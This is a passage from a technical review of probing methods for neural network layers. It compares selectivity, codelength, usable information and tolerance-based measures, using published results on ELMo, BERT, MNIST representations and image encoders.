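Usable information also explains how a later layer can rank above an earlier one, because computation can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything in the original text but is nearly useless for prediction until someone decrypts it. Computation cannot add mutual information, so by that measure the raw input always ranks first or ties for first.

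Rank and nuclear norm both fit this framework if a researcher uses loss in place of accuracy. Capping the rank of linear probes at 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a chain of growing families, and gradually raising a cap on their nuclear norm gives another. Scoring layers at a fixed cap compares their usable information for one of these families. Both chains grow towards the full set of linear probes, so the two measures must order the layers the same way once the caps are loose enough to make no difference. They can conflict only where a cap still lowers performance. A hypervolume includes that region, so the rank and nuclear norm hypervolumes can order the layers differently even when both measures give the same order for unrestricted linear probes.

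As $n$ grows, codelength comes to rank layers in the same order as usable information. If the probe reaches the best loss in its family, the codelength is $n H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid h)$ bits plus the extra bits needed to learn the probe. Suppose one layer needs $C$ more bits for learning than another but saves $\delta$ bits per label afterwards. Its codelength becomes shorter than the other's after about $C/\delta$ labels, which in the parity example is 20/0.469, or 43. If two layers have nearly equal usable information, $\delta$ is tiny, and the bits needed for learning can decide the order for any dataset of realistic size.

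A researcher has to estimate usable information from a finite sample, and here the complexity of the family enters in another way. Xu and colleagues prove that, if all log-probabilities lie between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ the estimate from $N$ examples misses the true value by at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity of the log-probabilities that the family can produce. This complexity typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so reducing the bound to a tenth takes about a hundred times as much data. The bound is larger for families that can fit random labels more easily. A flexible probe may reveal a difference between two layers that a linear probe cannot use, but it may need many more labelled examples to distinguish that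 difference from estimation error.

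## Do selectivity and description length put a model's layers in the same order?

Selectivity and description length order ELMo's layers differently. On part-of-speech tagging, description length ranks layer 1 above layer 2, and selectivity reverses that order. Description length is measured in bits and selectivity in accuracy, and only selectivity subtracts accuracy on a control task. The published numbers are detailed enough to separate the effects of these two differences, and they show that the subtraction causes the reversal.

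### Accuracy and selectivity in ELMo

Hewitt and Liang compared the two contextual layers on part-of-speech tagging and on dependency edge prediction, in which the probe has to find each word's grammatical head in the sentence. In "The fish was cold", for example, the head of *the* is *fish*. For the control version, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word.

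The simplest probe for this task is bilinear. It scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors with a learned matrix in between. The table gives accuracy in percent and selectivity in percentage points. Control accuracy is accuracy minus selectivity.

| Task and probe | Accuracy, layer 1 | Accuracy, layer 2 | Control, layer 1 | Control, layer 2 | Selectivity, layer 1 | Selectivity, layer 2 |
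|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 96.6 | 71.2 | 65.2 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Part of speech, MLP | 97.3 | 97.0 | 92.8 | 88.2 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.7 | 84.5 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependency edges, MLP | 92.5 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 88.1 | −1.0 | 1.4 |

Layer 1 has higher accuracy than layer 2 on both the real task and the control task in every row. Selectivity is real-task accuracy minus control accuracy, so layer 2 is more selective whenever layer 1's lead is larger on the control task. With a linear probe for tagging, layer 1 leads by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 on the control tags, so layer 2's selectivity is 5.4 points higher.

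For dependency edges, the order by selectivity depends on the probe. With the bilinear probe, layer 1 is ahead by half a point, because its lead on the real task is slightly larger than its lead on the control task. With the MLP, layer 2 is ahead by 2.4 points. The half-point lead is too small to rely on, because another of Hewitt and Liang's tables lists the same bilinear probe on layer 1, with the same settings, at 89.0 percent accuracy instead of 89.7. Adding dropout, which randomly zeroes part of the probe's input during training, raises the bilinear probe's selectivity on layer 1 from 6.6 to 16.7.

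Hewitt and Liang's text does not quite match their tables. They call layer 2 more selective with every probe on both tasks, but the bilinear row contradicts this. They also give 16.7 as the selectivity of the bilinear probe without dropout.

### Codelength and selectivity from the same probe

Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment with Hewitt and Liang's code and data. Their main probe is an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. They report accuracy and codelength for both the real tags and the control tags, so one table is enough to compute both selectivity and its equivalent in bits. Codelengths below are in thousands of bits (kbits), and the rows marked "control minus real" are calculated from their figures.

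| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better of layers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real tags | 93.7 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 1 |
| Accuracy, control tags | 96.3 | 91.9 | 89.4 | |
| Selectivity | −2.6 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 2 |
| Variational code, real tags | 163 | 85 | 103 | 1 |
| Variational code, control tags | 267 | 470 | 612 | |
| Variational code, control minus real | 104 | 385 | 509 | 2 |
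| Online code, real tags | 173 | 96 | 115 | 1 |
| Online code, control tags | 302 | 515 | 717 | |
| Online code, control minus real | 129 | 419 | 602 | 2 |

Accuracy and both codes put layer 1 first without the control task and layer 2 first with it, so switching from accuracy to bits doesn't change the order in either case. Dividing the code lengths instead of subtracting them also puts layer 2 first, because the variational code for the control tags is 5.5 times as long as the code for the real tags at layer 1 and 5.9 times as long at layer 2.

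Layer 0, the embedding layer, ranks last on every measure. Its vectors, like the control tags, don't vary with context, so a probe at this layer predicts the control tags more accurately than the real ones. Codelength and selectivity therefore agree on the order of two of the three pairs of layers, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.33.

Selectivity and description length still disagree about layers 1 and 2 when the probe's size changes. Voita and Titov tried ten settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. In all ten, the variational code is 17 or 18 kbits shorter at layer 1 than at layer 2, and the online code is 19 to 24 kbits shorter. Selectivity computed from the same figures is 2.3 to 6.6 points higher at layer 2 in all ten. The settings all use one model and one corpus, so they are not independent experiments, but they rule out probe size as the explanation.

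Accuracy alone does not reliably rank the two layers. Voita and Titov measured 97.48 percent at layer 1 and 97.31 percent at layer 2 with one random seed, but 97.38 and 97.48 percent with another. Codelength separated the layers clearly across five seeds, though the absolute difference was small. Averaged over the corpus's 950,028 training tokens, the variational code is about 0.09 bits per token at layer 1 and 0.11 at layer 2.

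### When the two codes disagree

Voita and Titov conclude that the variational and online codes agree, which is true for tagging. The two researchers also ran both codes on seven tasks using a version of ELMo trained on another corpus. The tasks include labelling the semantic roles of phrases, deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference), and classifying the relation between two nouns.

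| Task | Accuracy, layers 1 and 2 | Variational code, layers 1 and 2 | Online code, layers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8, 97.5 | 209, 252 | 192, 216 |
| Constituents | 86.4, 85.1 | 603, 719 | 570, 680 |
| Dependency labels | 94.0, 92.8 | 80, 94 | 74, 82 |
| Named entities | 95.0, 95.3 | 27, 30 | 27, 26 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9, 90.2 | 228, 272 | 212, 245 |
| Coreference | 92.9, 92.2 | 50.3, 56.8 | 51, 55 |
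| Relations | 75.2, 77.0 | 8.0, 8.4 | 8.8, 8.6 |

On five tasks, accuracy and both codes rank layer 1 above layer 2. On named entities and relations, the variational code still ranks layer 1 higher, but accuracy and the online code rank layer 2 higher. Voita and Titov's statement that layer 2 is worse on all tasks is therefore true only for the variational code.

The two layers differ little under the online code in both cases. The compressions for named entities are 19.8 and 19.9, practically a tie. For relations, the codelengths differ by 0.2 kbits on a dataset of only 6,851 training examples. Voita and Titov don't report how much these codelengths vary between seeds, so neither case is firm evidence of a reversal. But the cases show that a researcher can't substitute one code for the other when two layers are close.

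### What the subtraction penalises

Performance on control tags shows how easily a probe can identify the word a vector stands for. In ELMo this gets harder with depth, as the variational code for control tags grows from 267 kbits at layer 0 to 470 at layer 1 and 612 at layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this explains layer 1's lead in accuracy. Layer 1 is closer to the word embeddings, so a probe can more easily identify the word and use it as a clue, even if the layer doesn't represent part of speech any better.

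The figures support the first half of this explanation, that word identity is easier to recover from layer 1, but they don't show that the tagging probe has memorised words. At layer 1, encoding the tags takes 470 kbits when the probe has to learn an arbitrary tag for each word type. Encoding the real tags takes 85 kbits, including the bits that describe the probe, so that probe can't contain much of a word-by-word table of tags.

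However, the probe may use word identity more efficiently by learning one rule for many words, since words with similar embeddings tend to have similar tags. This is presumably why layer 0 needs only 163 kbits for the real tags, even though these tags, unlike the control tags, vary with context. A control task can't measure this shortcut because it gives similar words unrelated tags.

A more basic problem is that adding information to a layer can lower its selectivity. Suppose a researcher appends a one-hot code to each layer 2 vector, a list of zeros with a single one in the position assigned to that word. The new vectors contain everything the old ones did, and a linear probe can ignore the extra entries, so the best achievable accuracy on real tags can't fall. But the probe can now look up the control tag of every word in the training set. If control accuracy rose from 65.2 to 96 percent,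 roughly what Voita and Titov's probe reaches at layer 0, selectivity would fall from 31.4 points to at most 4. The variational code for the real tags would barely change, because under its prior, weights near zero take few bits to send.

So selectivity is a poor guide to which layer makes part of speech easier to predict. It is better suited to finding which layer has separated part of speech from word identity. A layer that grouped all the nouns together but kept no information about which noun each one was would have very high selectivity, and some researchers may want that abstraction.

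Even for this purpose, reporting the two codelengths separately is more informative than subtracting one from the other. Between layers 1 and 2, the variational code grows by 18 kbits for the real tags and by 142 kbits for the control tags. The difference score therefore mostly reflects that words are much harder to identify at layer 2, which a researcher can read directly from the control task. The codelength for the real tags would also show that layer 2 is slightly worse for predicting tags.

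### The dispute over control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject selectivity altogether. They argue that probing should estimate the mutual information between a representation and a property. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so they recommend the best-performing probe regardless of its complexity. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the property.

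They make two objections to control tasks in particular. First, the tasks are unlike language because they give each word a single fixed tag, whereas a real word such as *love* can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Second, choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people also learn a language partly by memorising its words.

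Hewitt and Liang had given an example of how an unselective probe can mislead. They compared the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten MLPs trained on layer 1. The MLPs often labelled a singular proper noun ending in *-s*, such as *Systems* in the company name "Environmental Systems Co.", as a plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combines separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name, which the linear probe is less able to do. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reply that the MLP is more accurate overall, so it should mislead less often. Both claims can be true, because a probe can make fewer errors in total but more of a particular kind.

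Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues also reinterpret the comparison of ELMo's layers. With an MLP, layer 2 fails to beat an untrained network that mixes in context. They describe this baseline as word-type vectors and take the result as a sign that the probe is too simple. Layer 0 does consist of word-type vectors, and layer 2 scores well above it in Voita and Titov's experiment, at 97.3 percent against 93.7.

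The larger difficulty for Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues is that mutual information can't rank layers when every layer gives each context a different vector. They prove that a layer's vectors for a sentence then contain exactly as much information about its tags as the sentence itself, so all layers tie. They accept this consequence and conclude that future work should define how easily a probe can extract information. Codelength is one attempt at such a definition.

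Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction. A probe's cross-entropy loss equals

$$H_q(Z \mid h) = H(Z) - I(h; Z) + \mathrm{KL}$$

where $I(h;Z)$ is the mutual information between the representation and the tag, and KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. The loss can be low because the representation is informative or because the probe has learned the task well. These are different causes, even if both may be present.

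### Are control functions equivalent to control tasks?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues propose a replacement for control tasks. A control function $c$ alters the representation and leaves the labels alone. Theirs replaces the contextual vector with a vector that depends only on the word. They call the resulting improvement the gain:

$$G = H(Z \mid c(h)) - H(Z \mid h)$$

This is how much better one can predict the tag from the contextual vector than from the word by itself.

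They estimated the gain of multilingual BERT, a 2018 language model, over fastText word embeddings in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs and kept the best. On part-of-speech tagging, the estimate was 0.16 bits in English, or 4.4 percent of the uncertainty about the tag. It was negative in six of the languages. The true gain can't be negative here, so even after this thorough search, the estimates partly reflect how hard it is to learn from a finite dataset.

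The gain treats layers quite differently from selectivity. Since $c(h)$ depends only on the word, $H(Z \mid c(h))$ is the same for every layer. It cancels when one layer is compared with another:

$$G_1 - G_2 = H(Z \mid h_2) - H(Z \mid h_1)$$

Ranking layers by gain is therefore the same as ranking them by loss with no control. For example, if we use ELMo's context-free layer 0 as the control function and subtract codelengths in the same way, the gain is 163 − 85 = 78 kbits at layer 1 and 163 − 103 = 60 kbits at layer 2. Layer 1 still ranks first, whereas layer 2 ranks first with a control task.

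Yet Zhu and Rudzicz claim that control tasks and control functions are equivalent. They write the control version of selectivity in terms of cross-entropy, with $\tilde Z$ for the control tag:

$$H_q(\tilde Z \mid h) - H_q(Z \mid h) = I(h;Z) - I(h;\tilde Z) + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}} + \text{constant}$$

They then assume that the control tags are independent of the representation, which makes $I(h;\tilde Z)$ constant. What remains looks much like the error in estimating the gain, and they treat the rest as irrelevant.

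This assumption is false for Hewitt and Liang's control task. The tags are random, but each one is a fixed function of the word, and the vector reveals the word. Probes could not otherwise reach 90 percent accuracy on control tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when a random model replaces the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

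The proof can also work under the weaker assumption that every layer preserves the word's identity, because this makes $I(h;\tilde Z)$ as large as possible at every layer and therefore constant. But $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}}$ then contains all the differences between layers in how easily a probe learns the control tags, and in Voita and Titov's experiment those differences determine the order of the layers. The equivalence fails for ranking layers because $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}}$ varies with the layer, while its counterpart for a control function does not.

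The experimental evidence for equivalence concerns choosing a probe for a fixed representation, not ordering layers. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings, then ranked these combinations by selectivity and by gain. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish.

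They call this high agreement because the correlation is similar to that between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. But all of these correlations are low, so none of the pairs of criteria they compared agrees closely. In ELMo, by contrast, switching from accuracy to bits did not change the order of the layers.

### Shuffled labels as a control

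Many later papers compute "selectivity" with controls that differ from Hewitt and Liang's, and the choice of control affects whether subtracting its accuracy can reorder layers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies small networks on synthetic tasks such as parity, which means tracking whether a sequence has contained an even or odd number of ones. Its control gives each sequence another sequence's complete series of labels, which no probe can predict on new data. Mean control accuracy on the parity task stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 percent across all layers, which is chance. Subtracting it lowers every layer's score by about the same amount, so selectivity ranks the layers almost exactly as accuracy does.

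A shuffled control can also reorder layers for a reason unrelated to word identity. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten language models with 304 million to 32 billion parameters. They used ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, to predict people's ratings of words on 58 properties, such as pleasantness and concreteness. They measured performance by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the ratings that the probe predicts. They defined selectivity as $R^2$ on the real ratings minus $R^2$ on shuffled ones.

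Each test uses words that the probe has not seen, so memorising the shuffled ratings makes its predictions worse. $R^2$ drops below zero when predictions are worse than always guessing the average, and Tikhomirova and Wulff found control values between −0.58 and −0.01. Subtracting a negative number raises the score, so their selectivity is higher for a layer whose probe overfits random ratings.

For example, suppose layer A has an $R^2$ of 0.60 on real ratings and −0.05 on shuffled ones, and layer B has 0.55 and −0.15. Layer A predicts the real ratings better, but layer B has the higher selectivity, 0.70 against 0.65. This version of selectivity raises a layer's score when the probe does especially badly on shuffled ratings, whereas Hewitt and Liang's version lowers the score when the probe succeeds on random labels.

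In the five encoder models, which read a text in both directions at once, the best layer falls in the last fifth of layers in 29.66 percent of cases by plain $R^2$, but in only 7.41 percent by selectivity. The choice of measure therefore changes the best layer in at least 22 percent of cases. In the five decoders, which predict each word from the preceding ones, the shares are 0.52 and 0.86 percent, so late layers are rarely best by either measure.

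When a late encoder layer has the highest plain $R^2$ but not the highest selectivity, its probe must have done less badly on shuffled ratings than the most selective layer's probe. Vector size may contribute, since the same ridge penalty constrains a probe less when its inputs are larger. Tikhomirova and Wulff don't test this, but they find that the late layers are worse on average by both measures, so this broad conclusion doesn't depend on the control.

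### Comparisons in later models

Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) conducted the most detailed layer-by-layer study with codelength, *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*. They computed online codes for five tasks at every layer of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, three language models of similar size with different training objectives. For labelling grammatical dependencies, compression in BERT rises from 5.99 at the embedding layer to 15.25 at layer 8, then falls to 11.06 at layer 12. XLNet peaks earlier, at 14.13 in layer 6, and falls to 7.26. ELECTRA still has a compression of 13.62 at its last layer.

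They did not use control tasks, so their results can't be checked against selectivity. They did compare codelength with an older way of ranking layers, in which a probe receives a mix of all the layers and learns how much weight to give each one. Researchers had taken a large weight to mean that a layer contains much relevant information. On this basis, an earlier study concluded that XLNet relies heavily on its embedding layer for coreference.

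Fayyaz and colleagues found that XLNet's embedding vectors are far smaller than those of its other layers. The probe may assign them a large weight just to bring them up to the same scale. When they probed each layer separately, compression at the embedding layer was relatively low. The mixing weights are therefore sensitive to scale, like the nuclear norm.

Codelength and ordinary performance mostly rank the three models in the same order. ELECTRA comes first on all five tasks, both by the compression of its best layer and by F1 score, which balances missed labels against false ones. Comparing each pair of models on each task gives 15 comparisons, and the order is the same on both measures in 13 of them. The two exceptions are on coreference and relation classification, where XLNet has the higher F1 and BERT the higher compression. On relation classification, XLNet has an F1 of 82.07 and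 a compression of 2.97, compared with 80.63 and 3.04 for BERT. But the F1 scores come from a mix of all the layers and the compressions from a single layer, so these reversals may not be due to the measure.

Studies of current large language models rarely report more than one kind of score for each layer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports two versions of selectivity alongside AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It covers only one layer each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so its scores can be compared across tasks and models but not across layers.

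Those comparisons are mixed. Among nine tasks in Llama, multistep arithmetic has the second-highest AUROC (0.879) but the second-lowest selectivity under one of the controls (0.132). On two of the nine tasks, which model has the higher selectivity also depends on the control. For instance, on a set of questions about penguins, Qwen has the higher selectivity under one control (0.274 against 0.240), while Llama does under the other (0.320 against 0.294). The two models' AUROCs on that task are practically equal.

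Nobody appears to have published selectivity and codelength side by side for the layers of a large language model in 2025 or 2026, although a paper on another subject could easily include the comparison in an appendix. The evidence that the two measures can rank a pair of layers in opposite orders therefore comes from ELMo, a model from 2018. But the same reversal can occur in any model where the layer that best predicts a property also makes words easier to identify.

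Some current work chooses a layer without using a complexity measure. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers of a model by cross-validated AUROC and takes the earliest one with the highest value. It keeps probe complexity fixed by using the same simple classifier at every layer, built from the average vector of each class. This method would choose layer 1 of ELMo if AUROC ranked the layers in the same order as the accuracy of Hewitt and Liang's linear probe.

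## Does the order change with the amount of training data?

The amount of training data can nearly reverse the order of representations. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of handwritten digits and the three layers of ELMo, each on a small and a large training set. The digit representation with the lowest held-out loss on the small set had the highest on the large one. ELMo's embedding layer also went from best to worst when ranked by codelength. They propose fixing a tolerance for the loss, which removes the dependence on dataset size, but the order then depends on the tolerance and still depends on the probe.

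### Three representations of handwritten digits

The digits come from MNIST. The first representation is the raw pixels, 784 numbers per image. The second, also 784 numbers, is the last hidden layer of a small network trained to classify photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The third is eight numbers from the bottleneck of a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct MNIST digits.

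Whitney and colleagues trained the probe, an MLP with two hidden layers of 512 units, at 20 dataset sizes from 10 to 50,000 images. At each size they averaged eight runs, each with a new random subset and a new initialisation. The tolerance is 0.1. All losses and codelengths are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Training images | Measure | CIFAR network | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
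| 60 | Held-out loss | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 60 | Codelength | 122.8 | 147.3 | 93.8 |
| 60 | Surplus description length | > 116.8 | > 141.3 | > 87.8 |
| 60 | Epsilon sample complexity | > 60 | > 60 | > 60 |
| 31,936 | Held-out loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 31,936 | Codelength | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| 31,936 | Surplus description length | 261 | 1,837 | > 1,705 |
| 31,936 | Epsilon sample complexity | 3,395 | 31,936 | > 31,936 |

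With 60 training images, the autoencoder ranks first by both held-out loss and codelength. With 31,936, the CIFAR network ranks first by both, but the pixels are second by loss and the autoencoder is second by codelength. The autoencoder probably leads with few images because it reduces each one to eight numbers, which a probe can learn from quickly. That compression probably also discards details that the probe needs when it has more data.

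The disagreement over second place is an instance of the catch-up phenomenon, and it would disappear with more training data. The code for the pixels is 103 nats longer than the autoencoder's, but it grows by about 0.03 nats less with each further label, so the two would be equal after about 3,400 more labels. At 50,000 images, the next dataset size, the code for the pixels would be a few hundred nats shorter.

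### The layers of ELMo

For part-of-speech tagging, Whitney and colleagues used Voita and Titov's code and their MLP with two hidden layers. They measured the loss at ten dataset sizes, with four runs at each, and added more sizes around the point where the loss falls below 0.1. The smaller training set in the table has 461 words, or roughly twenty sentences, and the larger one has about half the words in the full training set.

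| Training words | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Held-out loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Codelength | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 461 | Surplus description length | > 479 | > 529 | > 562 |
| 461 | Epsilon sample complexity | > 461 | > 461 | > 461 |
| 474,838 | Held-out loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 | Codelength | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| 474,838 | Surplus description length | > 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
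| 474,838 | Epsilon sample complexity | > 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

On the small set, layer 0 has the shortest code and layer 1 has the lowest loss. On the large set, layer 1 ranks first and layer 0 last on both measures. This fits layer 0's lack of context. A probe can quickly learn the usual tags of common words from layer 0, but it can never tell the noun *fish* from the verb.

The surplus figures for ELMo are inconsistent with the codelengths. On a single loss-data curve, the surplus must be at least the codelength minus $n\varepsilon$. For layer 1 on the large set, that minimum is 5,165 nats, but the reported surplus is 2,765. The extra dataset sizes may explain some of the gap, since a finer grid lowers the estimated area. Recomputing the surplus from the codelengths would give the same order at both sizes.

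### One measure at two sizes, or two measures at one size

In the tables, one measure can rank two representations differently on a small dataset than on a large one, and two measures can rank them differently on the same dataset. The three representations form three pairs, with the following reversals.

| Comparison | Digits | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss, small set against large set | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
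| Codelength, small set against large set | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Loss against codelength, small set | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Loss against codelength, large set | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Changing the dataset size reverses the order of six of the twelve pairs, while changing the measure reverses two of twelve. One of those two, layers 0 and 1 of ELMo, is close to a tie on the small set, where the layers' held-out losses differ by 0.01 nats, averaged over only four runs.

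This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of dataset size, because the large sets are 500 to 1,000 times the size of the small ones, and few researchers would choose a layer based on twenty sentences. But the choice of dataset size deserves at least as much attention as the choice between loss and codelength, and studies of different layers or models often use datasets of very different sizes.

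### How a fixed tolerance removes the dependence on size

Both measures that Whitney and colleagues propose stop changing once the loss falls below the tolerance and stays there. The CIFAR network reaches a loss below 0.1 at 3,395 images. Its surplus is 261 nats on a dataset of 31,936 images and would be the same on one of 50,000, but its codelength grows by about 0.05 nats with each additional label.

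All the entries for the small datasets are lower bounds, because the data ran out before exact values could be computed, so they don't establish a ranking. Whitney and colleagues regard this as the main advantage, since it prevents a premature choice. But it works only if readers don't rank the bounds themselves. At 60 images, each lower bound on surplus description length is the codelength minus 6 nats, so sorting the bounds gives the same order as sorting by codelength.

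A lower bound on surplus is sometimes enough to rank two representations. The total surplus for ELMo's layer 0 is unknown, but it is already far larger than layer 1's will ever be. Between pixels and the autoencoder, either could have the smaller surplus, because the pixels' is 1,837 nats and the autoencoder's is at least 1,705. Sample complexity does rank this pair, because the loss on pixels has reached the tolerance and the autoencoder's hasn't. If the autoencoder's loss stayed at 0.13 for about 4,400 more images, its surplus would exceed the pixels' and the two measures would agree.

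The published values are imprecise. Whitney and colleagues report the first dataset size at which they measured a loss below the tolerance of 0.1, and in the digit experiment each size is 57 percent larger than the one before. The pixels could therefore have reached the tolerance anywhere between about 20,400 and 31,936 images. The algorithm in their appendix also applies a stricter rule than their tables. To allow for noise, it treats a surplus as complete only if the measured loss is at most half the tolerance, or 0.05. The losses for layers 1 and 2 of ELMo end at 0.08 and 0.09, so under this rule both surpluses would be lower bounds and the order of the two layers would be uncertain.

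### Choosing the tolerance

A tolerance of 0.1 nats means that the probe typically gives the correct label a probability of about 0.9. At 0.8 nats the probability is about 0.45, which is lenient but might be good enough for a rough first pass over unlabelled text. If losses fall steadily with more data, the order of the representations in both experiments depends on which of these two tolerances is used.

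On the digits, only the autoencoder reaches a loss of 0.8 within 60 images, so it has the lowest sample complexity at that tolerance, but it has the highest at a tolerance of 0.1. The autoencoder also has the lowest surplus at 0.8, at most 52 nats, compared with at least 75 for the CIFAR network and 99 for the pixels. In ELMo, layer 0 reaches a loss of 0.8 within 461 words and layer 2 does not, but at 0.1 layer 2 ranks above layer 0.

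Changing the tolerance can therefore change the order, just as changing the dataset size did. But a researcher can often justify a tolerance, whereas $n$ is usually just the number of labels that somebody happened to collect. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an object detector that needs to be right on 80 percent of video frames. If labels are expensive, the best representation is the one that reaches that accuracy with the fewest labels. They also accept that if a project will only ever have one fixed set of labels, the accuracy of a probe trained on that set may be the better guide.

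Research on language models rarely has a product specification from which to take the tolerance. For benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues recommend publishing the tolerance together with a task and a standard probe. They suggest using a large model's validation loss as the tolerance, but this has two problems. That loss depends on how much data the large model had, so a benchmark with a larger dataset would get a stricter tolerance and perhaps a different order of representations. A small probe may also be unable to reach that loss on any layer, even if a large model can reach it from raw text, and then every representation gets only a lower bound. This nearly happened with ELMo, since none of its layers would have reached a tolerance of 0.07 instead of 0.1. Whitney and colleagues use 0.1 for both tasks without explaining the choice.

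A researcher who has measured the whole loss-data curve doesn't have to choose one tolerance. The sample complexity at any tolerance is the amount of data at which the curve reaches that loss, so publishing the curves lets readers apply their own tolerance and see where the curves cross.

### Changing the probe

Each of the two experiments uses a single probe, so they show robustness only to dataset size. In the parity example, the choice of probe determined whether the raw bits could reach a low tolerance.

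Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, varied the probe on six real image encoders with two architectures, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Two encoders were trained on labelled images (supervised) and four on unlabelled images, using DINO, BYOL, MAE and SimCLR. Li and colleagues ranked the encoders on each of 19 tasks and averaged the ranks, so a lower average is better.

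| Encoder | Accuracy, linear probe | Accuracy, best MLP | Codelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, DINO | 2.26 | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| ResNet, BYOL | 2.37 | 2.63 | 2.53 |
| ViT, MAE | 3.84 | 3.24 | 3.79 |
| ViT, supervised | 4.18 | 4.21 | 4.16 |
| ResNet, SimCLR | 4.53 | 4.63 | 4.21 |
| ResNet, supervised | 3.82 | 4.45 | 4.42 |

Replacing the linear probe with MLPs reverses two of the 15 pairs, and moving from MLP accuracy to codelength reverses one more. All three reversals involve the supervised ResNet, which is third with a linear probe and last by codelength. The top two places don't change. By Li and colleagues' own test, two average ranks must differ by 1.894 to count as different, and the reversed pairs all differ by much less. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that accuracy is inconsistent across probes.

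Their codelength is also unusual because it doesn't depend on one probe. Li and colleagues train linear probes and MLPs with up to seven hidden layers side by side, with many settings of each. Before seeing each label, they average the probes' predictions, giving more weight to probes that have predicted well so far. They also allow for a small chance that the best probe changes at each step, so the weight can shift from a linear probe to a deep MLP once there is enough data to train the MLP. Whitney and colleagues had suggested something similar to make their own measures less dependent on the probe.

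Switching lets a simpler probe make the early predictions while a slower probe is still learning, so the slower probe's early mistakes don't count against the representation. The order of two representations can still change with $n$, even when each has its best probe at every step.

Li and colleagues used PatchCamelyon, a set of images of lymph-node tissue, to compare probes on frozen BYOL features with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on raw pixels. A linear probe on the features performed better at first, but the ResNet-50 overtook it after about 150,000 examples. With deeper probes, the pretrained features generally kept an advantage. Whether the order changes with more data can therefore depend on whether the probe is linear.

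### Changing the training algorithm

An online codelength also depends on how the probe learns. Donoway and colleagues say explicitly that they do not use such codes to measure information in the representation. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* points out that an exact code would need a new probe for every label, so most researchers retrain the probe only between blocks. Li and colleagues instead keep updating the same probes and replay old examples, which tends to give shorter codes.

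These choices matter most when data are scarce. In the digit experiment, sending 60 labels without any model takes 60 × ln 10 = 138 nats. The code for the raw pixels takes 147, so on average the probe did worse than uniform guessing. A probe whose predictions stayed closer to uniform when it had few training labels would have narrowed the gap to the other representations. Whitney and colleagues tried stopping training early on small datasets, but this made no difference here. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) saw the same kind of excess loss in early blocks, especially when the first labels were unbalanced. Under a uniform prior, their variational probes often gave every input the same label.

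A fixed tolerance does not prevent this. If the tolerance is 0.1, and one optimiser gets the loss on layer A below it while another stalls at 0.12, the sample complexity of layer A is finite with the first optimiser and infinite with the second.

### Few labels and many labels in vision

Computer vision researchers have compared encoders at several dataset sizes for longer than language researchers have. Whitney and colleagues cite a paper by Hénaff and others for the claim that linear-probe accuracy is largely uncorrelated with accuracy when few labels are available. The conference version of that paper, Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2019), *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, does not contain this claim, and its figures suggest that the two are correlated.

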